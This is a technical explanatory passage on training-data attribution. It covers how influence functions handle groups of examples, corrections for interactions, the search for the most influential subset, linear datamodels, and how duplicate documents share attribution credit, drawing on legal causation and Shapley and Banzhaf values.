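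Koh and colleagues also tested two kinds of groups that arose naturally, measuring effects on the overall test loss. In a dataset of sentences about chemicals and diseases, they grouped the examples by the automatic rule that labelled them, and the rank correlation was 1. In a dataset of sentence pairs, they grouped the pairs by the crowdworker who wrote them, and the rank correlations ranged from 0.77 to 0.86 across different kinds of text.

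### When does the ranking survive?

To explain these results, Koh and colleagues compared the influence function with a more accurate estimate, the Newton step. Let g be the sum of the gradients of the removed examples, H the average Hessian over all n examples, and H_G the sum of the removed examples' Hessians. The estimated changes in the weights are

influence function: (nH)⁻¹ g

Newton step: (nH − H_G)⁻¹ g

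The influence function divides by the curvature of the loss over all the data, including the examples being removed, while the Newton step divides by the curvature over only the remaining data. For the ten numbers, g is −16, the total curvature nH is 10, and the removed examples' curvature H_G is 2. The influence function therefore gives −16/10 = −1.6, and the Newton step gives −16/8 = −2, which is the true change. The Newton step is exact for any quadratic loss, and it was also close to the true change in most of the logistic regressions.

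If leaving out H_G shrank every group's estimated effect by the same factor, the estimates would be the wrong size but would still rank the groups perfectly. Koh and colleagues bound this factor in one simple case, where each group consists of copies of a single example and the output is the model's linear prediction. The Newton estimate is then between 1 and 1 + σ/λ times the influence estimate, where λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights and σ is the largest curvature of the training loss. A strong penalty narrows this range, which makes the ranking more reliable. In the experiments, the correlation also generally rose with the penalty.

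With a weak penalty, the factor can be large for some groups and close to 1 for others. It is large when few of the remaining examples constrain the model in the same direction as the removed ones. Koh and colleagues built a small dataset in which the ranking fails for this reason.

Influence estimates for groups of different examples can also fail because leaving out H_G can change the direction in which the weights move. In an artificial dataset of 120 points with 60 features, Koh and colleagues picked the pairs whose removal changed this direction the most. They then constructed a test point for which the influence and Newton estimates were nearly unrelated and, for some pairs, had opposite signs.

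Koh and colleagues had to construct these counterexamples deliberately. On the real datasets, the correlations were much stronger than the theory guarantees, and the paper leaves the reason as an open question.

### Correcting the change in the weights

Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, add a second-order term to the estimated change in the weights. If the group makes up a fraction p of the data, removing it gives every remaining example a larger share of the average loss. This changes the first-order estimate to

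δ = (1/(1 − p)) (1/n) H⁻¹ g

The second-order estimate is then

δ + (p/(1 − p)) (H⁻¹ H̄ − I) δ

where H̄ is the average Hessian over the group. The added term is zero when the group's curvature matches that of the whole dataset. It increases the change when the group supplies more than its share of the resistance in the direction in which the weights move. Because it multiplies the Hessian of one member by the gradient of another, it depends on pairs of examples and isn't a sum of separate scores.

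The term assumes that the third derivatives of the loss are small. It grows with p/(1 − p), where p is the group's share of the data. This ratio is about 0.01 when the group makes up 1% of the data and 1 when it makes up half.

For logistic regression on handwritten digits, the second-order estimate correlated better with the results of retraining than the first-order estimate did. With half the data removed, its correlation was over 55% higher. The gain was slight for small random groups, but at least 15% at every size for groups from a single class.

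The correction did little to improve the estimates for neural networks. For a network with two hidden layers, both estimates were too small, and neither correlated significantly with the results of retraining.

### Correcting the change in the output

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, keep the first-order estimate of the weights and instead account for the curvature of the measured output. Let uᵢ = H⁻¹∇L(zᵢ, θ̂), so that the estimated change in the weights is (1/n) Σ uᵢ over the group. A second-order expansion of the output m around the trained weights gives

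Δ(G) ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇mᵀuᵢ + (1/2n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ κ(i, j)

κ(i, j) = uᵢᵀ H_m uⱼ

where H_m is the Hessian of the output. The first term is the usual sum of influence scores. The second covers all pairs of members, including each example paired with itself. The terms κ(i, i) belong to the effect of example i alone. Each pair of different examples appears twice, so its interaction is κ(i, j)/n².

For the squared mean, each of the 10s has u = −8, and H_m is 2. The estimated interaction is 2 × 64/100 = 1.28, compared with a true value of 1.53. The table shows each method's prediction for removing both 10s.

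| Estimate | Change in the mean | Change in the squared mean |
|---|---|---|
| True change | −2 | −4 |
| Sum of two separate retrainings | −1.78 | −5.53 |
| Sum of influence functions | −1.6 | −6.4 |
| Curvature of the training loss (Basu and colleagues) | −2 | −8 |
| Curvature of the output (Heo and colleagues) | −1.6 | −3.84 |
| Both | −2 | −4 |

Each correction leaves out one source of interaction. Correcting only the weights makes the prediction for the squared mean worse, because two errors had partly cancelled each other. The prediction for the mean doesn't change when only the output is corrected, because the mean is linear.

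### Which pairs overlap and which complement each other?

If the output is a loss that curves upwards around the trained weights, κ is positive when two examples push the weights in similar directions. Removing both examples then raises the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects, and adding both lowers it by less.

For logistic regression with two classes, Heo and colleagues derive the sign of κ from the labels. Let σ be the probability that the model gives to class 1, and let y be the true label, 0 or 1. The gradient of the loss on an example with features x is (σ − y)x, so

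κ(a, b) = (σ_a − y_a)(σ_b − y_b) · x_aᵀ M x_b, with M = H⁻¹ H_m H⁻¹

The error σ − y is negative for every example of class 1 and positive for every example of class 0, so the product of two errors is positive when the labels match and negative when they differ. The last factor measures how similar the two inputs are and is positive for similar ones.

Two similar pictures of cats provide overlapping evidence, so the second helps less than it would without the first. A picture of a cat and one of a similar-looking dog complement each other because together they show where the boundary between the classes lies.

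The formula extends to deep networks if one replaces the features with the gradients of the network's outputs. The sign rule then needs further conditions, such as the network mostly predicting the right classes. In three image classifiers, including a ResNet-9, average κ was lowest for pairs of examples from different classes that look alike and highest for pairs from the same class.

### Does the correction work on neural networks?

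Heo and colleagues tested their estimate on six combinations of dataset and model. One used logistic regression, four used small networks, and one used a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10. For each combination, they built 50 groups by picking a random training example and adding the examples whose predictions were most similar to its own. Groups had 400 members, or 100 for the small concrete-strength dataset. They then retrained without each group and measured the average loss on held-out data.

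The first-order sum's rank correlation ranged from strong on handwritten digits to almost zero on the harder tasks. Accounting for the output's curvature gave the highest correlation in all six cases and raised it by up to 0.67. All groups within each combination were the same size, so differences in size can't explain the agreement. With 50 groups, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.14, so the largest gains are convincing but small ones are open to doubt.

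Adding the correction from Basu and colleagues as well either made little difference or substantially lowered the correlation, even though the two corrections together are exact for the ten numbers. Heo and colleagues argue that a neural network's retrained weights may not change smoothly as the group counts for less in training, so a second-order expansion of those weights is unreliable. The loss, however, is a smooth function of the weights.

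They also used their estimate to choose training data. Adding a group to the data flips the sign of the first-order term but not of the interactions. If the output is a loss, the algorithm repeatedly adds the candidate i with the lowest value of

−(1/n) ∇mᵀuᵢ + (1/n²) Σⱼ κ(i, j) + (1/2n²) κ(i, i)

where j runs over the examples it has already chosen. The first term favours candidates that help on their own, and the second penalises those that resemble earlier choices.

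Heo and colleagues used this rule to choose 5% of about 270,000 instruction-following examples for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, with a separate selection for each of seven tasks. They compared it with random selection, the first-order sum, LESS, RDS+ and NV-Embed. The last two select the examples whose text representations are most similar to the task's. The table gives scores out of 100 for four of the tasks and the average over all seven.

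| Selection method | GSM8K (arithmetic) | AQuA (algebra) | HellaSwag (common sense) | SQuAD (reading) | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.8 | 24.7 | 56.5 | 75.8 | 63.0 |
| First-order sum | 19.4 | 20.6 | 48.7 | 76.9 | 57.3 |
| LESS | 41.8 | 8.8 | 62.1 | 76.7 | 61.2 |
| RDS+ | 58.4 | 24.7 | 52.2 | 57.6 | 61.1 |
| NV-Embed | 58.0 | 8.4 | 53.9 | 76.5 | 61.8 |
| With interactions | 52.7 | 30.9 | 63.4 | 79.9 | 66.9 |

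Selection with interactions was best on five of the seven tasks and beat random selection on all of them. It took about as much computing time as the first-order sum. In a smaller experiment on handwritten digits, small subsets chosen with the first-order sum contained examples from only a few classes, which explains how that method could do worse than random selection.

However, none of the competing methods penalises choosing similar examples. A simpler rule that combined influence scores with any measure of diversity might also have done well, so the Llama experiment doesn't show that the estimated interactions are accurate. The retraining experiments on smaller models test their accuracy more directly.

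### Why the top k examples may not be the most influential group

A user may want to know which k training examples would change an output the most if they were all removed. The usual shortcut is to score each example and take the k with the highest scores. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can fail even in linear regression, where one can calculate every effect exactly.

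For example, suppose the training points have x = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 and y = −1, 0, −1, 6 and −4. The best-fitting line is flat at zero, so the prediction at x = 0 is 0. We want to raise that prediction as much as possible by removing two points.

| Points removed | Prediction at x = 0 |
|---|---|
| x = 2 | 2.00 |
| x = −2 | 0.50 |
| x = 0 | 0.25 |
| x = 2 and x = −2 | 1.67 |
| x = 2 and x = 0 | 3.29 |

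The points at 2 and −2 have the largest separate effects, but removing both raises the prediction less than removing only the point at 2. Hu and colleagues call this cancellation. With the point at 2 gone, the line tilts upwards and passes above 0 at x = 0. The point at −2 now lies above the line instead of below it, so removing it then lowers the prediction.

The influence function also gives the points at −2 and 0 the same score, 0.2, although their separate effects are 0.50 and 0.25. In linear regression, the effect of one point equals its influence score divided by 1 − h, where h is its leverage, a measure of how strongly the point pulls the line towards itself. The leverage is 0.6 for the point at −2 and 0.2 for the point at 0. The influence function therefore underestimates effects most for points with high leverage.

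For two points i and j, the exact effect is

Δ({i, j}) = [(1 − hᵢ)(1 − hⱼ)(Δᵢ + Δⱼ) + hᵢⱼ t] / [(1 − hᵢ)(1 − hⱼ) − hᵢⱼ²]

Here hᵢⱼ measures how strongly one point's y-value affects the prediction at the other, and t is the sum of the influence scores the two points would have if they swapped residuals. For the points at 2 and −2, hᵢⱼ is −0.2 and t is 1, so the effect is (0.16 × 2.5 − 0.2)/(0.16 − 0.04) = 1.67.

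When hᵢⱼ is zero, the separate effects add up exactly. If it isn't zero for some pair, the term with t can make the points cancel, while the smaller denominator makes their joint effect larger. Hu and colleagues call the second case amplification. It is easiest to see for c identical points, where the ratio of the group effect to one point's separate effect is

c(1 − h)/(1 − ch)

In the example of the ten numbers, each number has a leverage of 1/10. Removing both 10s has 2 × 0.9/0.8 = 2.25 times the effect of removing one, and 2.25 × 0.889 = 2. If a point with a leverage of 0.3 appears three times, removing all three copies has 21 times the effect of removing one. A cluster of points can therefore be the most influential group even if no member ranks near the top on its own.

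### When does greedy selection help?

An adaptive greedy search removes the most influential example, refits the model, rescores the remaining examples, and repeats. In the five-point example, it first removes the point at 2. After refitting, the point at 0 has the largest effect, so the search finds the best pair.

Hu and colleagues proved that this works for pairs in a particular linear regression setting when two examples' effects cancel and the most influential single example belongs to the best pair. They also compared adaptive selection with the one-pass method on linear regression, logistic regression and a small neural network for handwritten digits. The groups found by adaptive selection were more influential on average at every group size. For the network, adaptive selection required retraining after each removal, and they averaged results over five models to reduce noise.

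Adaptive selection can't undo a bad first choice, so it can fail under amplification. Consider a line through the origin fitted to four points:

| Point | x | y | Score (x times residual) | Curvature (x²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 4.9 | 1.8 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 4.9 | 1.8 | 4 |
| D | 1 | −4.6 | −6.6 | 1 |

The slope is 2. Removing A alone lowers it by 0.33, and removing B or C alone lowers it by 0.30, so a greedy search removes A first. It then removes B, for a total drop of 0.96. Removing B and C instead would lower the slope by 1.8.

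### An exact search for one coefficient

Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, give an algorithm that finds the best group exactly in problems like this one. Removing a group lowers the slope by

(sum of the group's scores) / (sum of the remaining curvatures)

The numerator and the denominator are each a simple sum, although their ratio isn't. The algorithm uses a method for maximising ratios that Dinkelbach published in 1967:

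1. Start with a guess η for the largest possible drop, such as 0.
2. Give each point the value score + η × curvature, and take the k points with the highest values.
3. Set η to the drop that removing these k points would cause.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the chosen group stays the same.

With the four points and k = 2, the algorithm chooses A and B in the first round, which gives η = 0.96. In the second round, A has a value of 3.96, while B and C have 5.64 each, so the algorithm switches to B and C, and η becomes 1.8. It chooses the same pair in the third round and stops.

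Checking every group of 10 among 100 points would take about 200 days at a millionth of a second per group. The new algorithm found the most influential group of 100,000 among a million points in less than 0.2 seconds. On problems small enough to check every group, it always found the most influential one.

Konrad and Kuschnig applied the algorithm to seven randomised trials of microcredit. In two trials, removing a single observation reversed the sign of the estimated effect, and removing 15 was enough in all seven. The most influential group of size k often wasn't part of the most influential group of size k + 1. A greedy search usually came close to the largest possible change but chose a different group. In a trial in Mongolia, its earlier choices led it to worse groups, and the gap between its result and the largest possible change widened as the groups grew.

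The algorithm works for a single coefficient in a linear regression, or for a prediction that is a linear function of that coefficient. If the regression includes control variables, the algorithm first removes their contribution from the data, and it doesn't account for how removing a group would change that step. Neural networks don't have the ratio form the algorithm requires. For them, no known method is guaranteed to find the most influential group without trying every group, and Hu and colleagues suspect that even finding a group with a guaranteed share of the largest effect is hard.

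### Why linear datamodels predict random subsets well

The linear datamodels of Ilyas, Park and colleagues have one coefficient per training example and no interaction terms, yet they are good at predicting the outputs of networks trained on random subsets. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) explains how this is possible even when examples interact.

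Suppose each example has a 50% chance of being in the training set. Let xᵢ be 1 if example i is in the set and −1 if it isn't. One can write the output, averaged over seeds, as

f(x) = a + Σ bᵢ xᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼ xᵢ xⱼ + terms for larger groups

This formula can represent any function of the training set. The best linear datamodel keeps only a and the coefficients bᵢ, and the effect it assigns to each example is 2bᵢ, that example's average effect over random subsets. The variance it leaves unexplained equals the sum of the squares of all the other coefficients.

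Small interactions contribute little to the variance because their coefficients are squared. If 1,000 examples each have b = 1 and 1,000 pairs each have c = 0.3, interactions account for 90/1,090 of the variance, or 8%, and the linear predictions have a correlation of 0.96 with the outputs.

However, a dataset of 50,000 examples has over a billion pairs, so even tiny interactions could add up. Saunshi and colleagues argue that they probably don't, because networks trained on overlapping datasets tend to behave alike. To build a second training set from a first one, copy each example's status (in or out) with probability ρ, and otherwise draw it again at random. The average product of the two outputs is

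h(ρ) = B₀ + B₁ρ + B₂ρ² + B₃ρ³ + …

where B₀ is a², B₁ is the sum of the squared bᵢ, B₂ the sum of the squared cᵢⱼ, and so on. Interactions among many examples fade quickly as the overlap shrinks. If the output barely changes, they can't be important. More precisely, the share of h(1) that comes from interactions is at most (1 − h(ρ)/h(1))/(1 − ρ²).

Fitting a polynomial to h at a few values of ρ estimates this share without building a datamodel. The number of training runs needed depends on the desired accuracy but not on the size of the dataset. The estimated share was below 10% for almost half of 1,000 test examples.

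That figure probably overstates how well linear models work, because the total h(1) includes B₀, the square of the average output. Suppose the average output is 10 and its standard deviation across subsets is 1, due entirely to interactions. The unexplained share is then only 1/101, although a linear model can't predict any of the differences between subsets. Saunshi and colleagues also found that linear models fit best for test examples that networks got confidently right or wrong. Those examples have large average outputs, so the pattern might appear even if effects on them were no more additive than effects on other examples.

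### Why chosen groups are harder than random ones

A random group rarely contains many examples that interact strongly. Suppose 20 of 50,000 training images show the same unusual object. If we remove a random 1% of the images, the chance of removing two or more of the 20 is only 1.7%. Tests that remove random groups, such as those in MAGIC, therefore provide little evidence about the effect of removing all 20, which is the kind of group someone investigating a model's behaviour is likely to pick.

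Interactions in a chosen group also tend to have the same sign. A group of k similar examples has k separate effects but k(k − 1)/2 pairwise interactions, so doubling its size doubles the sum of the separate effects and roughly quadruples the sum of the interactions. In a mixed group, positive and negative interactions partly cancel.

A datamodel can have a low average error on random subsets and still have a huge error when a particular group is removed. If each example has a 50% chance of inclusion, a group of 20 images is entirely missing from only about one subset in a million. Even if the datamodel's errors on those subsets were 1,000 times its typical error, they would only about double its mean squared error.

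Saunshi and colleagues give an example in which the separate effects of removing images add up to far less than the effect of removing them together. Suppose a network classifies a query correctly if its training set includes more than half of 20 related images, and each image has an 80% chance of inclusion. Removing one of them from a random training set lowers the chance of a correct answer by only 0.4 percentage points on average, so the sum for ten images is 4 points. But removing any ten together leaves at most ten, so the chance of a correct answer falls from 99.7% to zero.

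Whether such interactions show up depends on which output is measured. Suppose the probability of a correct answer rises along an S-shaped (logistic) curve as the network sees more of the related images. The logarithm of the odds then rises in a straight line, and the separate effects on it add up exactly. Ilyas, Park and colleagues used a similar measure for their datamodels, and Saunshi and colleagues suggest that this choice may partly explain why group effects in those experiments looked additive. The effects there grew in proportion to the number of images removed, or more slowly.

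Hu and colleagues argue that the LDS is inherently biased toward additivity, because it adds up the scores of the examples in each random subset. A high LDS therefore doesn't show that a method can find an influential group.

Training noise makes it difficult to measure interactions directly in neural networks. The interaction between two examples depends on the average output after training on each of four datasets: one with both examples, one without the first, one without the second, and one without either. If the output's standard deviation across seeds is σ, reliably detecting an interaction of σ/10 takes about 3,100 runs with independent seeds on each dataset, or roughly 12,500 in total. Detecting a single example's effect of the same size takes about 3,100 runs in total.

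## Which copy gets the credit when training examples are duplicates?

When several training examples carry the same information, the credit each one gets depends on the attribution rule. Leave-one-out retraining can give every copy zero credit, even if the model couldn't have learned the information without them. Other rules divide the credit equally, shrink it with each further copy, or give it all to the earliest copy. The right rule depends on the purpose, and some rules reward people for submitting copies.

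### One fact in several documents

Suppose a model learns a fact if its training data include at least one of m documents that state it. The measured output is 1 if the model knows the fact and 0 if it doesn't. With two documents, removing either one leaves the other, so each has a leave-one-out effect of 0, but removing both lowers the output by 1. The output is overdetermined, meaning that more than one example would be enough to produce it.

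The Shapley value averages what a document contributes when documents are added in random order. Among m duplicates, only the first one added contributes anything, and each is equally likely to be first, so each gets 1/m of the credit. The Banzhaf value weights all subsets equally. A duplicate then contributes only if the other m − 1 are missing, which has probability (1/2)^(m−1). If random subsets keep a fraction α of the data instead of half, the average effect is (1 − α)^(m−1).

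| Documents stating the fact | Leave-one-out | Equal division (Shapley) | Banzhaf | Random subsets, 90% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.063 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.002 | one billionth |

Equal division is the only method whose scores always add up to the full effect. The Banzhaf values of ten documents sum to 0.02, as if the training data had barely contributed to the model's knowledge of the fact.

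Now suppose that two documents are both necessary for the model's output. One says that a bridge opened in the year a certain king died, and the other gives the year of his death. Removing either document lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the separate effects sum to 2, but removing both lowers it by only 1. The Shapley and Banzhaf values are again 1/2 for each document, so they can't distinguish a necessary document from a redundant one.

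Real models learn gradually, so copies rarely have an effect of exactly zero. *Simfluence* (2023) warns that influence functions split credit evenly among redundant examples, so that 100 examples of an essential fact could each rank below a unique example of something less important. The scores can shrink faster than an even split would suggest, because each extra copy reduces the remaining error and also makes the model less sensitive to the removal of any one example. Take a model with one parameter θ, a penalty of ½θ², and m copies of an example with the loss ½(θ − 1)². Training sets θ to m/(m + 1), and the influence function estimates that removing one copy lowers θ by 1/(m + 1)². With ten copies, each gets a score of 0.008 and the scores sum to 0.083, but removing all ten would lower θ by 0.91.

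*Integrated Influence* (Yang, Gu and Sun, 2025) gives a related example with no exact copies. A curve fits a training point perfectly, and removing the point leaves the curve unchanged because the neighbouring points still determine its shape. Leave-one-out therefore gives the point no influence on a test point right beside it. Yang and colleagues explain that removing an example takes away only its unique information, while the information it shares with other examples stays in the data.

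Their alternative starts from a baseline dataset whose labels carry no useful information, gradually changes all the labels to their real values, and adds up each example's contribution along the way. With ten copies and baseline labels of 0, each copy in the one-parameter example would get 0.091, and the total would be the full 0.91. But two people who choose different baselines can assign different credit.

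### The but-for test and its alternatives

Courts face the same problem when two people cause one harm. They usually apply the but-for test, which checks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. Leave-one-out retraining applies the same test to a training example. If two fires join and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, then neither fire caused the damage according to this test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* reports that judges have found this conclusion absurd and that the law uniformly rejects it.

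Under one alternative test, an act is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. Each fire passes because it was enough to burn down the house together with the dry timber and the air, which were not enough without it. Each copy of a document passes for the same reason. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) notes that writers commonly define overdetermination as two or more distinct sufficient sets of causes, none of whose members passes the but-for test.

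An engineer can apply this test to a model by removing all the known copies, retraining to confirm that the model no longer produces the fact, and then adding one copy back and retraining again. If the model now produces the fact, that copy was sufficient given the rest of the data. Training noise complicates the test because the model may learn the fact from that copy with some seeds and not with others.

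Someone who wants to make a model forget a false claim needs the but-for test, because they need to know whether deleting one document is enough. A publisher who wants to know whether an article could have taught the model the claim needs the sufficiency test.

Order can matter too. If one fire destroys the house before the other arrives, the law treats only the first as the cause. Similarly, the model might learn a fact from the first copy in the data order, leaving little for the second to add. But the model may partly forget the fact and relearn it from the second copy, so it isn't obvious which copy corresponds to the first fire.

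Another legal response is to describe the harm more precisely and ask whether the house would have burned down in exactly the same way. The Encyclopedia objects that with enough detail, everything becomes a cause of everything else. This is nearly true of neural networks. Long training amplifies tiny changes, so removing almost any document could change the exact probability of an answer.

A graded measure can assign partial credit instead of all or none. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern) defines a degree of responsibility, which *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) gives as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the cause. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other votes must change before any one vote is decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six voters who chose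 the winner has a responsibility of 1.

When there are m copies, each becomes decisive only after the other m − 1 are removed, so each has a responsibility of 1/m. Equal division gives the same result here, but not when the model needs both of two documents. Each document then has a responsibility of 1, because responsibility doesn't divide a fixed amount of credit.

| Question about one of two documents | Either suffices | Both needed |
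|---|---|---|
| How much does the output fall without it? | 0 | 1 |
| How much does the output rise if the model sees only this one? | 1 | 0 |
| Is it a necessary element of a sufficient set? | Yes | Yes |
| What is its degree of responsibility? | 1/2 | 1 |
| What is its Shapley value? | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| What is its average effect if subsets keep 90% of the data? | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Calculating a degree of responsibility requires knowing how many copies there are. Chockler and Halpern handle uncertainty about this with a degree of blame, which is the expected degree of responsibility given what someone knows. If a second copy exists with probability ½, the first copy's degree of blame is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75.

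### Near-duplicates and memorisation

*Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) shows how misleading the influence of a single copy can be. The researchers trained 1,000 GPT-Neo 1.3B models, which are small language models, on questions and answers. The data included 1,000 unique records and another 100 records with four near-duplicates each, made by replacing one random token of the answer. Each of these 1,500 records had a 50% chance of being in each model's training set.

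Researchers measured each record's self-influence, which is how much training on a record lowers the model's loss on that same record. They also gave models only the question and compared their answers with the original answer using BLEU, a measure of text overlap from 0 to 1.

| Average | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Self-influence | 1.410 | 0.495 |
| Overlap with the original answer | 0.070 | 0.363 |
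| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

Models reproduced answers that had near-duplicates in the training data much more closely than answers that had none, although each record's influence on itself was about a third as large. Someone who used this self-influence to look for privacy risks would therefore tend to overlook the records most at risk. The overlap between the models' output and the near-duplicated answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.313, so models did not reproduce all of these answers well.

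The self-influence of a record with five versions was 0.35 times that of a unique record. If one version had been enough to teach the model everything, the ratio would have been 1/16, because each training set included about half of the records, so the four other versions were all missing from about 1/16 of the sets. Further versions must still have lowered the loss, so this all-or-nothing calculation exaggerates how quickly a copy's influence disappears.

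The ratio of the largest influence on a training example to the second largest can reveal near-duplicates. Meeus and colleagues trained 1,000 image classifiers on random subsets of 20,000 CIFAR-10 images. Among images with above-median self-influence, the one with the smallest ratio had a self-influence of 0.6680, and another image influenced it by 0.6681. The two were visibly near-duplicates, and the next five images they checked also had near-duplicates. Comparing the images directly would take much less computation than training 1,000 models, but it wouldn't show how much the copies affect one another.

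Similar reasoning applies to copyright. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024) reports that removing training data changes generated samples less as the training set grows, until some samples can't be attributed to any training example. It suggests that such samples might fall outside existing copyright standards, because a model could generate them without any given training example. But if the data contains ten copies of a picture, the model may need at least one of them to generate a sample, without needing any particular copy. A test that removes one copy at a time can't rule this out.

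### When repetition hides the evidence

Attribution methods also have more trouble finding the documents that support a fact when many documents support it. The Controlled Attribution Benchmark, introduced in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tests this with invented facts, so the supporting documents are the model's only source. Its developers fine-tuned the language model Qwen3.5-4B on datasets that stated each fact in 1 to 50 differently worded documents. If N documents support a fact, a method's score is the share of them that it ranks in its top N.

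For facts about what made-up functions return, TRAK's score fell from about 0.9 with one document per fact to below 0.1 with 50, while EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding irrelevant documents with the same format as the queries reduced TRAK's score to almost zero. BM25, a standard word-matching search formula, did well throughout because the queries and supporting documents shared unusual names.

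The benchmark's developers call the problem dilution, but they don't mean that copies share the credit. Only a few tokens in each document carry the relevant evidence, and averaging scores over the whole document buries it. The usual training loss makes this worse. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token, then

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds

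where the log-odds are log(p/(1 − p)). When the model predicts a token with 99% confidence, the factor 1 − p shrinks its gradient to a hundredth of the log-odds gradient. Repeating a fact tends to make the model more confident about it, so the tokens that state the fact can end up with the smallest gradients.

The proposed fix uses log-odds gradients and averages only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with 50 documents per fact, a simple gradient-similarity method scored 0.01. Averaging only the top ten tokens raised this to 0.30, using log-odds gradients raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. Across six methods, the combination raised average scores by 35 to 72 percentage points.

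These scores measure whether a method finds the documents that state a fact, not whether removing one of them would change the answer. If 50 documents are interchangeable, each has a leave-one-out effect near zero, and a method that correctly reported this would score badly. The benchmark therefore measures something closer to the sufficient-set test.

A second experiment measured the effect of removing highly ranked documents from FTRACE-TREX, an existing collection of factual texts, and retraining. When the most documents were removed, the drop in factual accuracy grew from 8% to 40% for TRAK with log-odds gradients, and from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC with both changes. Selecting the top tokens made little difference here, so changing the gradient seems to be the more widely useful part of the fix.

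### Ranking texts that are nearly the same

When two near-copies have the same average effect, a ranking still has to put one above the other, so their order depends on noise. *SCARV* (2026) tests a way to make rankings of redundant text more stable. The method pools the scores of similar texts within each training run, passes part of the pooled score back to each text, and then takes the median over five seeds. The table gives the rank correlation between repeated rankings of training texts by their loss.

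| Dataset | One seed | Median of five seeds | Median plus pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews, with artificial redundancy) | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| MRPC (possible paraphrases) | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

Most of the improvement comes from using several seeds. The median of five normally distributed scores is about as noisy as the mean of 3.5 such scores, so the earlier formula for averaged scores predicts correlations of 0.84, 0.94 and 0.64. These are very close to the measured values in the middle column, so special treatment of duplicates can explain little of the improvement.

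Pooling helped most when there were few seeds or when the groups of similar texts were informative. These results come from simple classifiers based on word counts, though fine-tuning a small language model gave a similar pattern. More stable rankings were not reliably closer to leave-one-out results.

### What counts as a duplicate?

Whether two documents are duplicates depends partly on the model. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) compared the gradients of 1,000 web documents with those of altered versions. Some versions had missing words or odd capital letters, and others were translated into Chinese, French or German.

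In weaker models, a document's gradient was often no closer to its translation's gradient than to an unrelated English document's. In more capable models, the gradients of a document and its translation were increasingly similar. Kazdan and colleagues therefore define two documents as effective duplicates for a given model if the cosine similarity of their gradients is above a chosen threshold. Two documents can be separate evidence for a small model but near-copies for a large one, so attribution scores from the small model may give each too much credit in the large one.

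Larger datasets also contain more documents with nearly the same meaning. Kazdan and colleagues represented 192 million documents as vectors and measured the distance from each to its nearest neighbour in samples of different sizes. As samples grew, this distance shrank at a predictable rate at first, but much faster once samples exceeded about ten million documents. In a collection of AI-generated text, the faster decline began at about a tenth of that size.

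The evidence that this affects training is less direct. Kazdan and colleagues could not train models large enough to recognise duplicates by meaning, so they repeated exact copies, which they describe as a worst case. When the pool of unique documents was limited, the smaller models trained almost normally, but the larger ones had losses increasingly higher than expected.

Whether to treat two documents as duplicates also depends on the query. A model may learn when a bridge opened from both an English article and its French translation, but only the translation helps it learn French. Merging the two would make sense for a question about the bridge, but would hide a difference that matters for a question about French grammar. A single similarity score between whole-document gradients can't distinguish these cases.

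### Who gains from copying?

If influence scores determine payment, an owner can earn more by submitting duplicates. Suppose two owners each submit a document that would teach the model the same fact, and credit is divided equally among the documents. Each owner gets half. If one of them submits a second copy under another name, that owner's share rises to 2/3. In general, Burnat and Davidson (2026) note in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* that submitting h copies instead of one, alongside g rivals with one document each, raises an owner's share from 1/(g + 1) to h/(g + h).

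In *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) study data with diminishing returns, where an exact copy adds nothing. They prove that adding a copy never lowers the owner's total Shapley value and can raise it. The owner's total Banzhaf value stays the same after the first extra copy and falls with further copies.

In their example, an owner's data add 3 on their own, 2 on average after one rival's data, and 1 after the data of both rivals. These are the owner's total payments:

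| Copies submitted | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.33 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The Banzhaf value's advantage disappears if a buyer divides a fixed budget in proportion to the scores. In the two-owner example, each of the three documents has a Banzhaf value of 1/4, so the owner with two copies again receives 2/3 of the budget. Without a fixed budget, the copying owner gains nothing, but the rival's payment falls from 1/2 to 1/4. Leave-one-out is even easier to use against a rival, because copying a rival's unique document can reduce that document's score to zero.

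A rule that heavily discounts copies protects against this kind of gain from copying, but it also gives very little credit to people who independently supplied the same essential information. This problem is similar to the concern *Simfluence* raises about unique examples.

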